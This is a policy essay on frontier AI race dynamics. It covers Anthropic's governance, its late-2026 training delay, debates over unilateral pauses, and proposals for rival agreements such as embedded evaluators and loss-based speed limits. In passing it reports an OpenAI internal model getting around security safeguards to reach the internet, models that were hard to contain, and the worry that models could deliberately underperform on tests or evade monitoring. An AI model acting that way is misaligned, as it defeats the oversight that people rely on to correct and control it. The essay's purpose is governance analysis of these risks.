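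A public benefit corporation gives weaker protection. Its directors must balance profit with a public purpose, which lets them choose caution without breaching their duty to investors but does not force them to. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, not the people the purpose is meant to benefit. A company can also give up the status. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, but the public learned this only a year later. OpenAI's corporation has an additional safeguard, because the attorneys general got it to agree that its directors would consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

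Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share. Public shareholders therefore can't force out Amodei for putting caution ahead of the share price. This is better protection against investors than OpenAI had in 2023.

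The Trust protects much less against the founders. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and the employees can together overrule it. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, whose expertise is in financial crises. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a harsher critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the Trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It also accuses Anthropic of using secret severance terms to stop departing staff from criticising the company, until a scandal over similar terms at OpenAI. Such terms would matter because the trustees do not work at Anthropic and would need employees to tell them about a problem.

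Giving employees a part in overruling the Trust has some merit. Many of them joined because of the mission, and requiring their consent might stop the founders from overruling the trustees for profit. But it also writes into the rules what happened at OpenAI, where a chief executive backed by his staff defeated the board that was supposed to restrain him. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and many now own shares whose price they can check every day. If the trustees tried to stop the founders from releasing a model, the outcome could depend on which side those employees took.

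## Slowing down alone and using a lead

A careful developer that gets ahead of its rivals can either try to stay ahead or burn its lead, which means using the time it is ahead by to work on safety instead of further capability. For example, a company three months ahead would pause capability work, move its researchers and chips to alignment and security, and resume just before the runner-up caught up, with a safer system but almost no lead.

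A developer that stops permanently gives up its lead and drops out of the race. In a joint pause, its rivals stop too, so no developer needs a lead.

### From Magma to Plan C

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined this problem in a series of essays in 2022. (He later joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.) He imagined a cautious company called Magma that could soon build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and asked when Magma should deploy it. The AI may be misaligned if Magma deploys it too early, but if Magma waits too long, somebody less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which one runner's mistake can kill everyone.

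In an invented example, Magma's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed today and an 18% chance if deployed after another month of work. A rival has a 10% chance of deploying first during that month, and its system is 50% likely to cause a catastrophe. Waiting gives a total risk of 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 50% = 21.2%, which is more than 20%, so Magma should deploy now. If Magma thought the rival's system was only 25% likely to cause a catastrophe, waiting would give a total risk of 18.7%, and Magma should wait. A careful company with a low opinion of its rivals will therefore be willing to spend less time on safety, which makes Zarkesh's worry about Anthropic's view of OpenAI more serious.

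In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted the possibilities by how much political will there is. The percentages are his rough guesses at the chance that AI takes over.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Around ten years | 7% |
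| B | The US government, which protects the American lead | One to three years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | Two to nine months | 20% |
| D | A few people inside a company that mostly races | Very little | 45% |

If these guesses are right, having a leading company that is willing to use up its lead helps a good deal, even without government help. The largest gap in the table is between Plans C and D.

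In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander reduces the AI Futures Project's longer list of lettered plans to two (Alexander, 2026). Plan A is to work for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, Plan C is for the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, research alignment, and at the last possible moment release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. They wait until then because their own AIs will be close to superintelligence and should be much better at helping with the research. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

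### What three months can buy

A three-month lead buys at most three months of full-time safety work, however the developer spreads it out. Suppose that the leader keeps advancing at a fraction $s$ of its rival's speed and devotes the rest of its effort to safety. A lead of $L$ months then lasts

$$T = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

months. At half speed, a three-month lead lasts six months, but only half the effort goes into safety, so the total is still three months' worth. Going slowly does give long experiments time to finish. Stopping at the end gives researchers more advanced models to study.

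Leaks shorten the lead. If a developer is three months ahead and rivals gain a month by copying its published methods and hiring its staff, two months remain. If a foreign intelligence service steals the model weights on the first day of the pause, the developer has no lead over that country.

AI can make the same months more productive, but only for some kinds of work. Suppose that AI quadruples the pace of research. Three months then span a year of earlier progress in capability. Work that needs human judgement, such as deciding whether to believe a model's reassuring answer, still gets three months. If a share $h$ of safety work needs people and AI speeds up the rest fourfold, the work done in three months is equivalent to

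$$\frac{3}{h + (1-h)/4}$$

months at the old pace.

| Share of safety work that needs people | Equivalent months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| 10% | 9.2 |
| 25% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 4.8 |
| All | 3 |

If a quarter of safety research depends on people, it would make less than seven months' worth of progress while capability research, if AI can do all of it, would make twelve. That is a reason to hold capabilities constant during those months rather than only hire more safety researchers while the race continues.

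Faster research can also shrink a lead. If a rival is three months behind at the old pace of research, and AI quadruples the rival's speed while the leader pauses, the rival catches up in about three weeks. The lead stays at three months only if the rival has to wait for its own AI to become as useful as the leader's. The rival is less likely to have to wait if the leader sells its best models to everyone, including rivals.

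Two careful developers can get more time by pausing together. Suppose Alpha is one month ahead of Beta, and Beta is two months ahead of Gamma, which won't pause. If Alpha pauses alone, Beta catches up in a month. Having Beta pause too gives Alpha three months before Gamma catches up. But Gamma will pass Beta after two months, so Beta has a reason to end its pause by then unless Alpha shares its work. A joint pause also adds almost no time if a third company is right behind them both.

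A leader that slows down alone delays more dangerous AI by the length of its slowdown or its lead, whichever is shorter, because once the lead is gone, another developer determines how fast AI advances.

### How long are the leads?

When Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic in November 2026, he wrote that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when the time comes. The two estimates are compatible, since "a few months" is roughly the largest gap Amodei expects between the American companies.

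The estimates for China are just as imprecise. Raschka's comparison of the best open-weight model with Claude gave a gap of about three months, and Epoch AI's long-run average is seven months, so Amodei's range is at the high end. All of these estimates depend on which tests are used and which models companies choose to release.

The gap appears much bigger in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. If the Chinese site tripled its capacity every year, it would reach the present capacity of Colossus 2 in about 2.4 years.

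Chinese models are only months behind, so comparing two data centres is a poor guide to the lead. Companies can also train across several sites, use better algorithms or distil other people's models. Compute might matter more if AI systems come to do most of the research, because the country with more chips could run more of them. A lead of a few months could then start to grow, though it might not if ideas keep spreading as easily as they do now. This evidence is not precise enough to plan a pause to the nearest week.

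Governments can lengthen a lead by slowing the other side down, even if nobody at home speeds up. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to do this, including one on chip security, and Mowshowitz agrees with him. However, tighter controls would also give Beijing more reason to see an American pause as part of an attempt to win.

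### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

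Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came from pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models), the teams that push the frontier. Dozens of their colleagues had moved in the preceding months. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but presumably a much larger share of those teams. If they stay in their new jobs, the move could matter more than the six-week delay. RogerDearnaley made a similar point in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, saying this was "not just a delay".

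Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause was to last until the company had better filters against misuse. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model until it could test the model further.

Customers could still use every current Claude model, including two that Anthropic had released on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that it would make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". If it makes up for a third, the net delay is four weeks.

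Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It intends this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait of 60 days or more. If a developer trained three such models a year, the 14-day waits would add up to six weeks, and 60-day waits to about half the year. Older models could still help with the research during these waits.

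Anthropic was partly burning its lead. It gave up time at the frontier and put people on safety work, but it continued capability research, and it acted before training the new model rather than when superintelligence was close. The delay was probably not trivial. A few weeks earlier, the nonprofit METR had estimated from internal data and interviews that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress on such tasks as twelve weeks in late 2025.

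The benefit to the world depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is a month ahead, its delay holds back the frontier by at most a month. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that risk halves with every 12 to 24 months of extra preparation. At those rates, a month cuts the total risk by a relative 3% to 6%, so a 20% risk would fall to roughly 19%. Anything Anthropic's safety teams achieve in that time would be an additional benefit.

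Investors did not seem to mind. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Other news also affects a single day's price, but the rise would have encouraged a company that had feared its new shareholders would punish any delay.

### How OpenAI and Google reacted

Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Landymore found it absurd that the head of one of the biggest AI companies was calling for somebody to slow AI down.

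OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did, although the same-day essay looks like a response to Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. That delay can't have been a reaction to Anthropic's, and the security failure is enough to explain it. Lotz also notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

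Google had shown no sign of slowing down. Rojas mentions that Google and OpenAI had kept up frequent model updates, which could help them win customers from Anthropic while its new releases are on hold. But a model released in December finished most of its training earlier, so releases in the first few weeks are weak evidence of how a rival reacted.

### What employees feared

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought engineers could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating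 whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

If the report is right, the public rankings don't show who is ahead, and a company deciding how much of its lead it can give up may be guessing. The report also makes the delay look less sufficient, because postponing the next model does nothing about a dangerous one that already exists. The limits on internal use may have been more urgent. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

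The fears help explain why Anthropic acted, though Amodei gave a different reason, a higher standard of safety. But the fears don't measure the danger. Axios did not publish the tests, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Opinions inside Anthropic also vary widely. Lotz cites another Axios report that some employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep control, a view Amodei has rejected.

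### "Against SURA"

If some employees think training should stop, why shouldn't a careful company simply stop? Alexander calls this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, careful companies must stop whatever the others do, careful employees must resign even from alignment jobs, and a careful country must ban or heavily restrict AI even if other countries carry on. His case against it has roughly four premises:

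1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. Without one, humanity's chances depend heavily on careful companies being ahead and using their lead well.
3. A company that stops alone, or loses its careful staff, throws that chance away while the race continues.
4. Stopping alone does little to bring about a global pause and may even make one less likely.

He concludes that people should work for a pause and keep Plan C ready as a backup.

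In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the first two premises, given how uncertain everything is, and considers them Alexander's strongest point. He rejects the other two as general rules. An extreme campaign might damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable versions to help it on balance. He also thinks people who resign and raise the alarm obviously draw attention to the danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation partly supports this, since it led a television interviewer to ask Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. It is much less obvious whether such questions bring a treaty any closer.

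The dispute is easier to see with numbers. Let $q$ be the chance of a global pause if the careful company stays in the race, and let stopping raise it by $\delta$. Let $a$ be the chance that things go well with a pause, and $c$ the chance without one if the careful company is still racing. If it has stopped, $c$ falls by $k$. Stopping is better when

$$\delta(a-c) > (1-q-\delta)k$$

Greenblatt's guesses give $a = 0.93$ and $c = 0.80$. If the careful company's exit turns Plan C into Plan D, $k$ is 0.25. With $q = 0.05$, stopping would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 5% to about 68% to be worthwhile. It has no realistic chance of doing that, so these numbers strongly favor Alexander's position.

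Suppose instead that racing goes badly most of the time even with a careful company in front, so that $c$ is 0.3, and that the company's exit lowers it by only 0.1. Stopping then has to raise the chance of a pause from 5% to 18%, which is still a lot to ask of one company, but not absurd. If Mowshowitz is right that a reasonable version doesn't hurt Plan C at all, any increase in the chance of a pause is enough.

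The argument is mostly about how much a careful leader would achieve with its lead. A company that stops gives up the chance to use its lead, which is a smaller loss if the lead is three weeks than if it is nine months. But a company with a three-week lead would still lose its influence on rivals and governments, which may matter more than three weeks of research.

Decker (2026) makes the economic case for Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and that if the leaders stopped, the followers would catch up and companies would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.) He also sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a company that gave up its lead now would waste it, but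 it would also have plenty of time to try for an agreement.

People can agree with Alexander about the odds and still work on a pause. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* points out that far more money goes into making the race turn out well than into stopping it, so another researcher or million dollars may do more good on a pause, the less likely plan. This is a good argument about where to donate or work, but it doesn't address whether a company with a frontier model should stop training the next one.

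### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of stopping alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause. A frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If this does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

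Using part of a lead to pause avoids the main drawback in Alexander's third premise. If a company with a three-month lead tries a one-month pause and the attempt fails, it still leads by two months and has done a month of safety work. A company with a three-week lead would be behind after the same pause. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that holds back can also make matters worse if the next two companies are closely matched.

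Irving argues that seeking a joint pause with rivals first is not always easier than pausing alone. A company can define its own pause to suit its teams and projects, whereas a joint pause needs a definition that fits every company. A company that promises to pause if others do must also act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do.

He has a point, but his plan has a similar problem at the end, when the company must decide whether the attempt has failed. If a rival announces a vague slowdown after three weeks, the company has to choose whether to continue the pause. Commercial pressure would favour ending it, while the staff who had just moved to safety work might favour continuing. Fixing an end date in advance would help, although rivals who know the date can wait for it.

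Like Irving's plan, Anthropic's delay is limited and moves staff to safety work. But it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, whatever rivals do.

### Racing until the last moment

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that the plan is functionally almost the same as the openly domineering plan of winning the race for one's own side. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate so that they will have more power than the bad guys. He would rather follow rules that make the world better if everyone follows them, and "race ahead because you are trustworthy" is a bad rule in a world where everyone thinks they are trustworthy.

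*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. This differs from a plan to dominate, but outsiders can't see the difference until the company stops, and its rivals have to decide how to react long before then.

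CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is already following something like Plan C. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then use up its lead on alignment research, and finally complete the "intelligence explosion" and gamble on a pivotal act, one decisive step to end the danger from other projects. CA23 describes this plan as deeply flawed, but also as one of the few fully worked-out plans for lasting safety, and possibly the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

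Anthropic has announced no such gamble, but the accusation exposes a gap in Plan C. Suppose a company uses up its whole lead, does excellent work and releases an aligned superintelligence the day before a careless rival finishes its own. Unless governments have stepped in by then, the aligned system must be able to stop the rival's system or defend the world against it, and the company will be under enormous pressure to do the stopping itself.

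A company also has to recognize when it has reached the most capable AI it can control, and stop there. If AI has quadrupled the pace of progress and the company stops two weeks late, it overshoots by two months of progress at the old pace. It would then be doing its alignment research with the help of a system it might not control. Stopping earlier is safer, but a weaker system helps less with the research. With a lead of less than a month, the company has hardly any room for error in either direction.

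### Signs that a slowdown worked

The safety work should be the easiest thing to check. Anthropic said in November that it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. If it starts training in January, it could say which standard it set, what it could not do in November and what its outside evaluators found. A delay by itself proves little, because companies postpone training runs for many reasons, such as late chips or an unfinished data centre. A list of people who changed teams isn't enough either, because it shows effort rather than results.

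It would count against the slowdown if the reassigned staff drifted back to their old teams in the spring, or if Anthropic went ahead with training and then found problems that the extra weeks should have exposed. An extension might be the most persuasive evidence in its favour, because a company that announced in January that its work was not good enough, with rivals catching up, would be giving up part of a lead it plainly wanted to keep.

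Rivals' reactions are harder to judge, because nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a company with a two-month lead delays for six weeks. If the runner-up carries on as before, the lead falls to about two weeks and the frontier advances six weeks late. If the runner-up also delays for six weeks, the frontier still advances six weeks late, but the lead is intact, so the company has room to delay again. If the runner-up sees a chance to overtake and gains a month by working faster, it takes first place and the frontier advances only a month late.

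Public statements can't distinguish these outcomes, and release dates are only a little better, because companies choose them for commercial reasons. METR's method is more promising. In 2027, METR could repeat its measurement of Anthropic's pace and, if OpenAI and Google gave it access, measure theirs the same way. If Anthropic had slowed down and the others had not, the world would have gained at most as much time as Anthropic's lead, and another company would make the next decision about when to stop.

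## Agreements between rivals

A developer can delay the frontier by more than its own lead only if its rivals slow down too, and each rival would then gain by secretly not slowing down.

### What an agreement has to do

An agreement has to cover every developer near the frontier. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped, Chinese developers would take the lead within about three to seven months, going by estimates from Raschka and Epoch AI.

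The parties also have to be able to detect cheating quickly. If they agree to advance at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed, it gains half a month of progress on the others every month. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it each month, it cheats for ten months on average and gains five months of progress, compared with only one month if they have a 50% chance. Since the leading companies are seldom more than a few months apart, a five-month gain could decide the race.

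If a developer breaks the agreement, someone has to punish it. If the other developers can only respond by racing again, they hurt themselves too, so they may prefer to overlook the violation. A government could fine the company or block its model, and chipmakers could stop selling it chips. In the race game that Han and colleagues studied, punishment worked when it directly slowed the offender.

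Finally, no party will sign if it expects to end up much worse off than by racing. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of limit. Say the leader is six months ahead. If everyone agrees to go at half speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level, so the lead doubles. If they agree on a ceiling at that level instead, the leader stops and the follower catches up in six months. Leaders will therefore tend to prefer speed limits and followers ceilings.

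### Making second place less costly

Rivals can agree more easily if losing matters less to them. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows when OpenAI would want to honour this promise. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5 and OpenAI is 0.3 behind the leader. If both companies race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and OpenAI loses and gets a payoff of 0.3. If OpenAI drops out, the leader can adopt full safety and OpenAI gets 0.5, so it does better by keeping its promise. But once the leader has moved to full safety, OpenAI could return to the race, overtake with a safety level just under 0.7 and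 get a payoff of nearly 0.7. The leader would therefore be unwise to move to full safety unless the promise was binding. If enmity is 1, OpenAI gains nothing from a rival's success and has no reason to help.

The charter does not bind OpenAI much. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that it never defines a safety-conscious project or says what counts as close, so OpenAI could avoid the commitment without changing any stated standard. OpenAI would also be judging a competitor, which gives it an incentive to decide that the competitor doesn't qualify. It came nearest to using the clause in November 2023, when, according to press reports, the directors who had just dismissed Altman asked Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic. He declined. They also wanted him to replace Altman, so they may not have had the charter in mind.

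#### The Windfall Clause

A pledge of money is easier to write into a contract. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any profits so enormous that only transformative AI could produce them. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to the race model. Let $\tau$ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let $w$ express how companies feel about the donations, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Winning is then worth $1-\tau w$ instead of 1, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from $e$ to $e(1-\tau)$. The companies behave as if enmity were

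$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

The leader can therefore keep a safety of $\Delta/e'$ instead of $\Delta/e$. The table uses $e = 1$, $w = 0.4$ and a gap of 0.3.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

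Even the company leading the race does better by promising to give away 80% of the prize, because the promise makes it much more likely to survive and have a prize to share. A 5% pledge, the size of Anthropic's gift of stock, has almost no effect. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from such pledges in the most dangerous races, and seldom want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead.

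The clause has no effect if $w = 1$, so the money must go to causes that all the competitors value. It also works only if the others sign, and Bova and colleagues suggest making it take effect only once everyone has. They recognise that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt a lawsuit to collect the money. Investors could end the pledge long before that. OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits was the nearest real equivalent, and the company dropped it before earning a windfall. Founders who still control their company are the most likely to honour such a pledge, if they sign early and give the beneficiaries a right to sue.

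#### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and that people, funds and governments all over the world be able to buy their shares. Rivals who owned shares in the company that won the race would lose less by being beaten. Bostrom thinks this model would include foreigners better than an American national project would, and would be easier to set up than a joint world project, because company law and stock exchanges already exist.

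Anthropic's share sale was only a small step in this direction, because the company sold about 5% of itself and its founders kept most of the votes. China also restricts its citizens' purchases of foreign shares. And part-ownership doesn't stop companies from competing hard. Google holds about 14% of Anthropic and still tries to beat it.

American courts would protect foreign shareholders in normal times, but the US government might not in a crisis. Chinese investors will remember that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves. Shares also mostly distribute money rather than control, so a Chinese fund with 3% of Anthropic would have no say in what the US military did with Claude.

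### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei proposed direct limits on the race in September 2026. His plan has three steps, which the parties can take in any order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
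2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic has already started working with such evaluators. In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI could not completely take over its own improvement, and would regulate the pace of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic meant its own delay and 14-day wait as first steps.

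Each measure has loopholes and would help some competitors more than others.

| Measure | How a company might get round it | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and audits | Choose easy tests or lenient auditors | Companies that already do them, such as Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Keep sensitive work on systems they don't see, or hire them away | Companies that already host them |
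| A wait before a new model may do AI research | Make many small upgrades, none of which counts as a new model | The current leader, whose lead would last longer |
| Export controls alongside global talks | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or distil American models | All the American developers |

Embedded evaluators matter most, because none of the other limits would be believable without somebody inside to check. Karpf's main objection is to these evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose huge fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts until Enron collapsed.

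Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the group Amodei names as an example, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

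This reflects a broader complaint that AI companies should not set their own pace at all. Karpf thinks that the proposals suit Anthropic and that the company can revise any that get in its way. He would rather see existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission act more aggressively.

Amodei is asking for law, which answers the charge of pure self-regulation. Even in September he wanted governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators, and a speed limit set by law would still bind Anthropic once it became inconvenient. But this doesn't answer the charge that the company is helping to write its own rules, and Anthropic's leaked bill strengthened that charge by letting developers pay the evaluators.

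Banking has a better arrangement than the one in the bill. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, charges them fees but employs the examiners itself. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Copying this would address most of Karpf's worries about pay. But it would put federal employees inside Anthropic while another part of the government calls the company a supply-chain risk.

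### Published prediction losses

A limit on progress needs a number that companies can compare. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring how well models predict text before any further training, and published the results for OpenAI's own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were too urgent to wait.

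Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, then its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A perfect predictor would score 0. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. (Perplexity, the other name in use, is $e^{\ell}$, or about 2 in this case.)

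*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

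Rivals may not have long to reach an agreement. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on text from its own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the old rate, but takes seven weeks at the new one.

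#### Whose models would the limit stop?

Anthropic would have been the first to reach a limit on loss per token. As Davidmanheim notes, it splits text into more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose OpenAI divides a passage into 130 tokens and has a loss of 0.70 per token, for a total of 91. If Anthropic divides the same passage into 180 tokens and predicts it equally well overall, its loss per token is only 0.51. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. They were right about the adjustment, because measuring loss per character removes the difference. But a rival inclined to distrust OpenAI could easily have taken the first version for a trap.

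A harder problem is that the measure covers only the first stage of training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but listed three drawbacks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o scores 127, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

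Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could worsen its measured loss with almost no harm to the model. The third is that companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

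Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would escape the limit. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights and compared their capability scores with their loss and release date. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best open models rose by 13.3. A cap on loss could therefore slow progress by about half at most. At that speed, a dangerous capability that had been a year away would arrive about 11 months later, or between four and 22 months later across Ivanov's margin of error. That is far more than Anthropic could achieve by delaying alone. But Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to the leading closed models, and companies under a cap would put more into the later stages of training than they do now.

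#### Cheating, and progress in reserve

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a company could cheat on such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but a company might find subtler tricks, such as training on data that worsens the score in ways that are hard to undo. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

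They also worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies were not allowed to use at full scale. A thief could use these methods immediately, and so could a company that broke the agreement or waited for it to end. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because it would gain some time and members could tighten it later. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging disputes, and Pachocki did not say who that would be.

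Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual danger, but a company could still game them by training a model to do badly on the tests, or the model might do badly on purpose. A few days before Kaplan's reply, Zarkesh warned that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might find it hard to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. Kaplan's objections fit that description, but his comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is hard to rebut, and Anthropic did return OpenAI's gesture by publishing its own figures.

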